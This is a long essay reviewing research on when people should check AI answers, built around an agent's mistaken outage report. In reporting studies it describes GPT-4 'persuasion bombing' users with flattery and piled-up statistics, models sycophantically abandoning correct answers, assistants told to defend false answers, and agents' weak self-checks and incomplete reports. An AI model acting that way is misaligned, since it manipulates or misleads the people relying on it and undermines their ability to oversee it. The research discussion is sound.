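Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of what can happen next, *GenAI as a Power Persuader* by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues. Professionals at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies when 72 of the consultants questioned its conclusions. (An article by Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, which may include people who never challenged the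 model.)

When consultants first challenged an answer, GPT-4 tended to reply with more statistics supporting the same conclusion, much of it material they had not asked for, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*. If they pressed further, the replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Continued questioning produced a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly "we" language. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

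Walsh describes what GPT-4 wrote but doesn't say how often the consultants changed their minds. He also doesn't compare these cases with ones in which GPT-4 was right and should have defended its answer. Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Both objections are fair, but the second is more serious, because defending a reasonable business judgment isn't an error.

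Flattery may make an AI more persuasive. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high when the AI's opening message contained flattery. But the researchers did not vary flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

Many models have the opposite fault and abandon their answers too easily when users push back. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) reports this for seven models. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes a trend toward sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, in models that were newer at the time. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), the older Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 dropped 27% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones when asked "Are you sure?" When the user flatly contradicted it, it dropped 70% of its right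 answers and 97% of its wrong ones.

Bayes' rule gives the value of such a reply as evidence:

odds after the reply = odds before × (rate of that reply when right ÷ rate of that reply when wrong)

Suppose the engineer thinks the assistant's answer has an 80% chance of being right, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the assistant defends 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, even a vigorous defence is almost no evidence that the answer is right. It multiplies the odds by 1.06, which raises the chance to 81%.

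DeepSeek-V3's replies would be somewhat more informative. If it kept its first answer after "Are you sure?", the chance that the answer was right would rise from 80% to 88%. If it dropped the answer, the chance would fall to 64%, so the answer would still be more likely right than wrong. If the model gave way after a flat contradiction, the chance would fall only to 74%. If it stood firm, the chance would rise to 98%, but the model would stand firm only about a quarter of the time.

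These calculations require rates that a user is unlikely to know and that vary greatly between models and instructions. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the AI advisors were instructed never to back down. They openly conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a true one, so a concession was strong evidence that the advisor's answer was false. However, GPT-5 made no concessions in 702 conversations, so users could not have relied on concessions to detect its errors.

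In the outage, the agent never opened the logs that recorded the refused connections, so any defence of its report would rest on the same incomplete evidence as the report. If the engineer started undecided and treated the report and two rounds of defence as three independent sources, each right 80% of the time, the odds that the report was right would seem to be 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, and the engineer would feel 98% sure. But if the defences only restate the report, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%.

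Asking the agent to go back to the servers for new evidence is more useful than asking it to justify what it has already written. But the agent still decides what to look at and what to report, which is a reason to follow the advice in Walsh's article and check facts outside the chat.

### Months of use

Jones and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that feedback affects trust, especially the third, in which feedback was randomly assigned. But they are a poor guide to how much an engineer will trust an assistant after six months. Each participant had five short conversations in a single session, averaging little more than a minute each in the first experiment, and was not paid extra for accuracy. Such pay might have changed how participants used the feedback. The assistants were also told to argue for false answers, and an ordinary assistant's unintended errors may leave different clues.

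Tadepalli (2026) argues more generally in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. The essay is mainly about influence on matters such as elections, where a message has to compete for attention. People who ask an assistant about an outage have already decided to listen to it, so the gap between studies and practice may be smaller for them. Still, the 67% is not a reliable estimate of how often professionals give up correct conclusions.

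Real assistants are also much harder to tell apart than one that is always right and one that is always wrong. An assistant that is right 97% of the time has an 86% chance of getting five answers in a row right, and one that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance, so five verified answers barely distinguish them. Over 50 answers, the chances of a perfect run are 22% and 0.5%. The engineer would need to verify dozens of answers of the same kind to tell which assistant they had.

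Long experience can make trust too slow to change. An engineer with ten times as much experience, Beta(80, 20), would lower their estimate only from 0.80 to 0.76 after five known errors. That small change is sensible if the assistant and the questions are the same as before, but too small if the company has switched to a new model or the assistant is now dealing with a kind of fault it handles badly. The extra vigilance that follows a visible failure also tends to be brief.

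Errors come to light faster in some investigations than in others. A programmer who can reproduce a bug at will can apply the assistant's fix and see within minutes whether it worked. A doctor may wait days for a test result, and a patient who recovers might have done so without the treatment. Someone researching a historical question may never learn the answer. Jones and colleagues point to similar problems with financial and career advice, where results come late, and with business decisions, where an outcome has many causes.

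The lost orders resemble the programmer's bug, because the engineer could see orders coming in immediately after removing the update. But the certificate had already been renewed, so orders would have kept coming in even with the update in place. The engineer could have tested the assistant's answer by putting the update back and watching whether orders stopped.

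## How users decide whether to check an answer

Putting the update back would have tested the report, but if the report was right, the shop would have lost more orders. The engineer could avoid that risk by spending six minutes reading the payment connection's logs, or by writing "cause unknown" in the incident record and continuing to look. After every answer, a user can likewise accept it, check it or leave the question open.

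### When a check is worth its cost

A simple model of the choice is that checking pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the extra loss if the user misses the error instead of finding it now, and c is the time and effort the check takes.

Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong (p = 0.10), a check has a 60% chance of catching an error (d = 0.6), a missed error wastes 180 minutes and the check takes 6. The check saves an expected 0.10 × 0.6 × 180 = 10.8 minutes, so it is worth the 6 minutes. An engineer who believes that p is only 0.02 expects to save 2.2 minutes and skips the check. The check is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 6/(0.6 × 180), or about 5.6%.

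Skipping a check is often reasonable. If the assistant is wrong only 2% of the time, the engineer is right to skip this check, even when the answer turns out to be false. Skipping also makes sense when a mistake is easy to undo or when the available check would rarely catch it. The usual measure of over-reliance counts every accepted error, including errors that were not worth checking for.

Leaving the question open can also waste time. Suppose it delays the repair by 30 minutes. That delay is wasted only if the answer was right, which it is 90% of the time, so the expected time lost is 27 minutes. The table gives the expected time lost for each choice, in minutes.

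| Loss if an error is missed | Accept | Check, and accept if nothing turns up | Leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 8.4 | 27 |
| 180 | 18 | 13.2 | 27 |
| 1,200 | 120 | 54 | 27 |

Checking is the best choice only in the middle row. When little is at stake, checking takes more time than it saves. When the stakes are high, a check that misses 40% of errors leaves too much risk to act on the answer. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that must decide whether to act on stored information. A perfect check would take 6 minutes however large the loss, so a better check is worth most when the stakes are highest.

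### The error rate users rarely know

The model's weak point is p, because users may not know how often the AI is wrong. One respondent quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) wanted to know "how frequently AI is wrong." A benchmark score would not tell the engineer the error rate for questions about the causes of outages.

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5.6%, the engineer would have to check 53 answers of the same kind and find no errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a case in which a missed error wastes ten hours. In that case, checking saves time on average at any error rate above 0.85%, and stopping is justified only after 352 checks find no errors.

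In Lijo's model, the worker also decides how long to check. Longer checks find more errors, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. In the ten-hour example, where an error takes five minutes to find on average, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per task but loses more than that to the extra errors that get through, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times less reliable than it is loses only 7 minutes, so a worker who is unsure how reliable the AI is does better to underestimate it. These figures assume that enough searching will find any error, which is optimistic when the available evidence doesn't reveal it.

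In the experiment with knowledge workers mentioned earlier, consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those who had the model and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 minutes for those without it, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if someone could later correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. Lijo also points out that the data can't show whether the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much or saw little reason to check because mistakes in the experiment did no real harm.

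### Effort and reward

One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they were more likely to check an answer when an error would have a greater impact, when their own knowledge helped less, and when the answer seemed less logical.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed a cost-benefit account of over-reliance in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust, and had found that explaining an AI's answers did not make people better at rejecting wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people choose how much effort to put into checking, and that they have no reason to check an explanation when doing so takes as much work as solving the original problem.

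In five studies, a total of 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

When the AI gave suggestions without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the route made no detectable difference on easy or medium mazes. On the hardest mazes, where tracing a highlighted line was far less work than solving the maze, it reduced over-reliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") were much harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

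People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. In the last study, people put a higher value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations of harder mazes.

These studies are good evidence that c and L affect reliance, but much weaker evidence about p, because the researchers deliberately kept trust neutral and gave no feedback after the practice rounds. The explanations were also unusually helpful because a wrong route always visibly crossed a wall, while the agent's report on the outage had no such obvious sign of error.

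Later work supports the account in part. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that of the cues in an answer that prompt scrutiny, those that make checking easier have more reliable effects. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who influence one another. Making checking easier did not by itself prevent widespread over-reliance in the simulation, because people still copied others who used AI without checking. Making other people's checks visible worked better. Although these people were simulated, an engineer whose colleagues all paste in AI reports unread may well feel similar pressure.

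### People who always check and people who never do

Making answers easy to check was not enough in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues with warm and neutral chatbots. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could open a Google search with one button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

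Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit websites or consult other AI tools. Neither the correctness of the answer on the screen nor the chatbot's warmth had a detectable effect on whether people checked, although warmth did affect agreement.

One likely reason is that the answers showed few signs of being wrong. The researchers had chosen plausible errors, and participants rated their familiarity with the topics at only about 2 out of 7. People who couldn't judge an individual answer had to rely on their general opinion of chatbots. Someone who assumes the same probability of error for all six answers will check either all of them or none, if the effort of checking and the stakes are similar each time.

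However, the researchers measured trust after the task. Some people may have trusted chatbots less because they checked and discovered how often the chatbot was wrong.

Participants also had little financial reason to check. A right answer earned 10 pence, so even a perfect check of an answer with a 50% chance of being wrong would have been worth only 5 pence, or about 14 seconds' pay at their rate of £12.50 an hour. The 82 people who always checked presumably had other motives, and more people might always check when a mistake could waste a day's work. Yazan and colleagues describe some of the constant checkers as under-relying on the chatbot, which seems harsh because the chatbot was wrong half the time.

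Visiting more websites did not predict accuracy. The researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was usually the most common misleading one in the search results. For example, it named Asian elephants as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins had done so in an earlier study, but the elephant study became better known. A search could easily turn up a page that supported the mistake, so checking was unlikely to reveal it.

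People who consulted more of the other AI sources, such as another chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, got more answers right overall, but the same person did no better on the questions where they consulted more. When the chatbot was wrong, consulting other AI sources had no detectable benefit. These results give weak support to the paper's suggestion that users check one AI with another.

Users may direct their checks better if the assistant tells them which answers are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people with an ordinary assistant did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. When the assistant showed its uncertainty about each answer as a whole, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Showing uncertainty word by word produced no such difference.

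### Giving up "I don't know"

The Next Web's figures on admitting ignorance, mentioned earlier, come from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

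Some participants could also get an answer from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. They could ask for its advice in the first four experiments, and it appeared automatically in the last. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
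|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The drop from 44% to 3% in experiment 1b is the largest of the five. Across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale among unpaid participants. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers where people would otherwise have given none. Earlier work on "cognitive surrender", the uncritical adoption of AI answers, had not measured whether people declined to answer.

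Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. In experiment 3, paid participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, and unpaid participants on 5.3. Accuracy with AI rose by five to seven points in all three experiments. Refusals with AI rose by about six points in experiments 3 and 4, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, but hardly at all in experiment 2, where participants were told the rule only once.

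Even so, paid participants answered far more often than was in their financial interest. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more likely right than wrong. At the rates in experiment 3, a person with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and a person without it about 3 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI makes people less willing, but not less able, to use their own judgment. The improvement with payment fits that conclusion, but paid participants with AI still did much worse than people without AI.

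An advantage of using questions the AI gets wrong is that if people stop saying "I don't know," it can't be because the AI gave them the correct answer. But participants couldn't have known that the AI gets these questions wrong. Most would have expected an AI to be right about a well-known film, and if it usually is, accepting its answer is sensible under the checking model. Three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments therefore measure the harm of relying on an AI for questions it can't answer, not how often people would say "I don't know" when using an AI that is usually right.

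They also don't distinguish good judgment from general distrust. The advice wasn't always wrong. One of the three stored answers about a cartoon turtle's colour was acceptable, and one about the football uniform arguably was too. Someone who copied every answer would have scored between 6% and 11%, about the same as unpaid participants with AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked anything up, so their results cover only whether people answered a question or left it open. That choice matters more in an investigation than in a film quiz, because an engineer who records the cause as unknown has a reason to keep looking.

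### When to check during a long task

A check is also worth more when more work depends on the answer. At a believed error rate of 2%, the engineer's six-minute check did not seem worthwhile when a missed error would waste 180 minutes. If a missed error would instead waste ten hours of work on the update's code, the check's expected saving is 0.02 × 0.6 × 600 = 7.2 minutes, so even this trusting engineer should check first.

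Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, applied similar reasoning to agents. Checking only at the end can force the agent to repeat everything after an early error, while confirming every step can take the user as long as doing the job by hand. Their model places checks to minimise the expected total time, including the time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps.

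In an experiment with 48 people, checks at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred the intermediate checks. The best spacing depends on the agent's error rate. The paper cites benchmarks on which agents completed only about 30% of multi-step tasks. Today's agents are more reliable, so the best checkpoints would be further apart. The method also relies on users recognising errors at checkpoints. In the outage, a checkpoint after the agent named the update would have helped only if the engineer had looked beyond the timeline.

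## Why many checks miss the error

An engineer who checks the report can still miss the mistake. The cost-benefit model's 60% chance of catching an error was an invented figure. The real chance depends on whether the person suspects a specific fault, chooses a check that could reveal it, produces the evidence, reads it correctly and then fixes the problem.

In the outage, the engineer would have to suspect the payment connection, decide to read its logs, pull up the right three hours, realise that the refused connections point to the certificate, and reschedule the renewal job to run before the next certificate expires. Someone with an 85% chance of completing each of these five steps would complete all five only 44% of the time.

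### Generic and diagnostic checks

The easiest check, having the agent rerun its log search, is generic. It might catch a wrong time in the report, but it would produce the same timeline whether the update or the certificate caused the failures. A diagnostic check would give different results depending on whether the suspected error is present. Asking whether any orders failed before the update went live is diagnostic, because earlier failures of the same kind would be strong evidence that the update wasn't the cause.

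Even so, a wrong answer can pass a diagnostic check. The certificate expired a few minutes after the update went live, so the engineer would find no failures from before the update. Suppose the engineer thought the report had an 80% chance of being right, and that another cause would have produced earlier failures half the time. Finding none would double the odds that the report was right, from 4:1 to 8:1. Correct reasoning would therefore raise the engineer's confidence in a false answer to 89%.

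| Check | If the update was the cause | If the certificate was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the log search | Same timeline | Same timeline |
| Look for failed orders before the update | None | None, as it expired just after the update |
| Read the payment connection's logs | No refused connections | Refused connections |
| Look up when the old certificate expired | Some other time | When the orders stopped |
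| Put the update back | Orders stop again | Orders continue |

Only the last three checks distinguish between these two causes, and the engineer would have little reason to try the third or fourth check unless they already suspected the connection or the certificate.

People also tend to look for confirmation when they check a claim. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes the positive test strategy, the psychologists Klayman and Ha's idea that people test a hypothesis by examining cases they expect to confirm it rather than those most likely to prove it false. According to *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), software testers run more tests that confirm a program's expected behaviour than tests that could reveal a failure. An engineer who believes the report will search the update's code for a bug, and in most code a determined reader can find something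 that looks like one.

### Following 71 silent errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on where checks fail. The study began with interviews of 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had been doing well. Some did so deliberately, while others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention, in one case after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. One interviewee said that even a long exchange with an agent can be mindless if the user only tells it "yes", "no" or to fix whatever didn't work.

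The researchers then had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short Python tasks. The agent wrote correct code on two tasks, made a visible error on two, and made a silent error on two. The visible errors caused the tests supplied with the task to fail, and a comment explained why. The silent errors passed those tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants had to get the supplied tests to pass before handing in their work, and the researchers told them that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

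One task was to write billing code that added up a gym member's approved charges, subtracted refunds and ignored cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds as well. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would asking the agent to check its work. A test with a cancelled charge would be more relevant but would still pass, because the code handled cancellations correctly. The fault shows up when someone enters a charge together with an equal refund. The total should be zero, but the code returns the full charge. (A smaller refund would also work, as would reading the code closely.)

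One participant did nothing on their last silent-error task, which left 71 to analyse.

| Stage reached | Tasks | What happened to those that went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error present | 71 | 6 had no checking beyond the supplied tests |
| Extra checking | 65 | 23 had only generic checks; 2 ended in a fix by another route |
| Relevant checking | 40 | 5 had tests of a different risk |
| Revealing evidence | 35 | 5 had evidence that the participant didn't recognise |
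| Error recognised | 30 | 4 had no successful fix |
| Error fixed | 26 | |

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 errors (39%), including two fixed by another route. They missed or failed to fix the other 43, although they had done some checking of their own in 37 of those cases (86%). In more than half of the 43 failures, the checking was generic.

With a 10% chance of error and 180 minutes at stake, the engineer's six-minute check would save an expected 7 minutes instead of 10.8 if it caught errors at this rate, so it would barely be worth doing. A better check would help more than a second check of the same kind.

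The 39% figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. Participants resolved the billing error in 9 of 12 attempts, but the room-booking error in only 1 of 12. The booking code was supposed to merge overlapping classes, but it also merged a class ending at ten o'clock with one starting at ten. To catch that error, participants had to think of testing back-to-back classes.

An investigator may find the first stage harder than these participants did. The participants could go through a written list of requirements line by line, but an engineer investigating an outage has no list of possible causes. However, one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, and an engineer whose shop is losing orders has more reason to persist.

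### Activity and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between how carefully people think they have checked, what they visibly do to check, and whether they find and fix the error, which they call effective oversight. The first two were poor proxies for effective oversight.

Participants rated their confidence that the finished code met all the requirements, giving a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%). In the first round of three tasks, their confidence averaged 4.12 when they had missed the error and 4.30 when they had resolved it. After they saw their first-round results, their average confidence on silent-error tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09 in the second round.

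People had a somewhat better sense of how thoroughly they had checked. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the error and 3.49 when they missed it. The 16 people who caught one silent error and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the one they caught. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. An engineer might therefore learn more from asking "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than "Am I sure?"

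Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Finding the error may explain part of the difference, because someone who finds one then has to repair the code and test it again. Five more minutes on a generic check would not have exposed the billing fault.

Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and cursor movement made no difference, and eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs of success either. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks and prompts could therefore easily reward the wrong people.

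Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they had rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. People who delegate work to agents every day may get better at giving instructions but not at spotting wrong results.

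*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* looks at behaviour in tasks that involve more text. Its 77 participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. They used a GPT-4 assistant that the researchers had instructed to give plausible false information and defend it. The researchers recorded actions such as scrolling, typing and pasting, and looked for sequences associated with over-reliance.

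People who over-relied on the assistant tended to paste long passages without editing them, scroll quickly to the obvious parts of the page, and return to the assistant's answer for each item they ranked. People who relied less on the assistant tended to read the task carefully before starting, edit what they pasted, and finish the ranking on their own after consulting the assistant. These are correlations from short exercises, and someone short of time may paste text without trusting it, so these behaviors can justify a second look but don't prove over-reliance.

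Nine participants, all of whom over-relied on the assistant, paused over the survival ranking and then typed, deleted and retyped questions to it. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" This participant had correctly suspected a fault, since the assistant had recommended matches for use on the moon, but put the question to the same assistant. Another participant described arguing with the assistant until "it convinced me". The assistant had been instructed to defend false answers, which makes this outcome more likely than it would be with an ordinary assistant.

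### Recognising the error in front of you

In ten of the 71 silent-error tasks, participants either had evidence of the error but didn't recognise it, or tested for a plausible risk that wasn't the real one. Both mistakes are easy to make when what is being checked is small and looks right.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues gave 86 Python programmers a series of short functions. Each came with an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if the function's result breaks a stated rule. Older OpenAI models had written the assertions, and the programmers judged whether each was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both kinds of assertion, whether or not their judgment was right.

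In signal detection terms, these rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a bias (c) of about 0.3. The programmers leaned toward accepting assertions, but their main problem was that they could barely tell correct ones from incorrect ones. Without this bias, they would have caught about 62% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 38% of the correct ones, and their overall accuracy would have been almost the same.

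The hardest example involved a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but under the incorrect assertion it had to return two. The assertion holds for many other lists, so a programmer has to think of a list with a repeated number to see the problem. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion judged it incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

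Ten other programmers reasoned aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged an assertion wrong, they worked through a counterexample, and in 14 of those 18 they did so to confirm an existing suspicion. Searching for a counterexample is one of the best ways to tell whether an assertion is wrong, but they mostly did this for assertions that already looked wrong.

Written explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. Experience did not help either, although Dissanayake and colleagues did find a link with skill. This difference may arise because writing one's own tests draws on programming skill more than judging a single line does, but it could also be chance, since the agent study included so few beginners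 and advanced programmers.

People also overlooked decisive evidence long before language models. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers trained the students to find faults by hand and warned them to check every diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 11 students followed it. Six had not checked every relevant reading. The other five had called up all the readings that showed the aid was wrong, but four of them seemed to have taken in little of what they saw.

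*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) calls this "looking-but-not-seeing" and distinguishes it from discounting, in which a person notices the contradiction but decides to trust the machine anyway. An engineer might scroll past the refused connections, especially in a long log, or see them and conclude that the update must have caused them too.

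### Leaving the check to the agent

Some participants in the silent-error study instead asked the agent to check its own work, telling it to handle unusual cases or write more tests. Professionals do similar things. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them from the same company. Several treated passing tests as proof that the agent's code was correct, or judged the work by the plan the agent had written beforehand. One gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if their answers agreed. The interviews don't show how many errors got through, but they suggest that people also rely on weak checks outside the laboratory.

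Like the human participants, AI agents in one study almost always checked their work, but most errors survived. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions. They detected 61% of the wrong ones and repaired 49% of those, so they both detected and repaired only about 30% of the wrong solutions.

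Agents' checks were right 93% of the time when they reported an error, but when they found none, the solution was correct only 52% of the time, partly because most of the first solutions were wrong. About 90% of correct solutions passed the checks and so did about 38% of incorrect ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 2.4. If the engineer was 80% sure of the report beforehand, a clean check of this quality would raise that to about 90%.

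Passing a test can also be weak evidence that the work is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to programs in several stages, and tests hidden from the agents checked whether each feature worked. Features passed the hidden tests 53% of the time when the agent's own final tests had passed, and 48% of the time when the agent's tests had failed. After a stage went wrong, agents failed to notice the earlier error 95% of the time. Many of the features that passed the agent's tests but failed the hidden ones contained faulty logic or rested on a misreading of the instructions. An agent that has misread its instructions is likely to write tests with the same misunderstanding.

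Checking work in a fresh session can catch more errors. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had an agent write three small programs and tests for them. They planted 46 faults, one at a time, in reference versions of the programs and ran the tests on each faulty version. The agent's own tests caught 85% of the faults on average. A second session of the same model, which had not seen the first session's conversation, wrote tests that caught 95%. It wrote some of these tests from the specification alone, before seeing the code.

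The advantage came from two of the three programs, and a model from another company did no better than the original agent's tests. The agent had written all three programs correctly, so the experiment measured how well its tests caught faults that someone else introduced. Still, the engineer could apply the same idea by giving a new session the servers' logs without the first report and asking it what stopped the orders. That session would not see the first agent's conclusion, but it might still make the same mistake if the logs left out the payment connection.

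### After a visible failure

A visible error may make people check the next answer more carefully. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came directly after a task with a visible failure. They resolved only 1 of 11 (9%) when they had completed one correct task in between.

Those 11 tasks came from six people. Each participant met the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so the low figure may reflect who those six people were as much as the order of their tasks. Across the whole study, participants did about equally well on silent errors before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%). The low figure is therefore weak evidence that vigilance fades that quickly, though it is a reason to test whether it does.

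The spacecraft experiment suggests that seeing an early mistake can have a longer effect. Half of the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start. When it failed again after five correct diagnoses, none of the 22 students in this group followed it, compared with 6 of the 22 who had never seen it fail. After 20 correct diagnoses, 2 students in the first group and 3 in the second followed a wrong diagnosis, so the early mistake no longer clearly affected how many were fooled. But students who had seen it kept looking at slightly more of the relevant readings throughout the roughly two-hour session.

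Learning about their own mistakes may have helped the programmers more than seeing the agent's. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed them which of their first three solutions had been wrong. The share of silent errors they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checking in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but it helped them more in the second. When they had revealing evidence, they recognised the error in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

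Practice with the tasks may account for some of the improvement. The results also showed participants that the agent's work could contain hidden errors, and one concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". The shop engineer got no such hint, because reversing the update seemed to work.

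## How long and plentiful output hides errors

The shop engineer read a short report. The agent's full trace recorded its steps, the sources it opened and the reasons it gave. An engineer could have worked out from the whole trace that the agent never opened the payment connection's logs. But the trace had no entry noting this, so the engineer would have had to go through every file the agent did open and notice that the logs were not among them.

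If the trace runs to 12,000 words, reading it takes 50 minutes at 240 words a minute. With a 10% chance of error and 180 minutes at stake, even a check that always found the error would save only 18 minutes on average, so reading the whole trace isn't worth the time. A 480-word summary takes two minutes to read, which is worthwhile if it would expose more than about 11% of errors. But a summary leaves out most of the steps, and even a careful reader can't find the error in it if the faulty step is one of those left out.

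### Too much to read

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use the coding agent Cline to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers paid most attention while the agent was planning. Once it started writing and running code, two of them looked away from the screen until it produced a result or asked a question. Both were also quick to prompt it for the next step while a lot of new text was still on the screen. Afterwards, none of the four could correctly recall how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did.

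The engineer whose remark gave the paper its title was also the one who noticed inconsistencies in the output and kept correcting the agent until the result was right. People can skip the trace and still check the work, at least when the error shows in the result. The study had four people, one task and no comparison group, so it can't show that the amount of text made attention fall. Boredom from waiting for the agent to finish could also explain the drop, since waiting is dull even when the agent writes little.

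A model's written reasoning can be hard to follow even for people who try. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described it as too long and repetitive, and they had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction.

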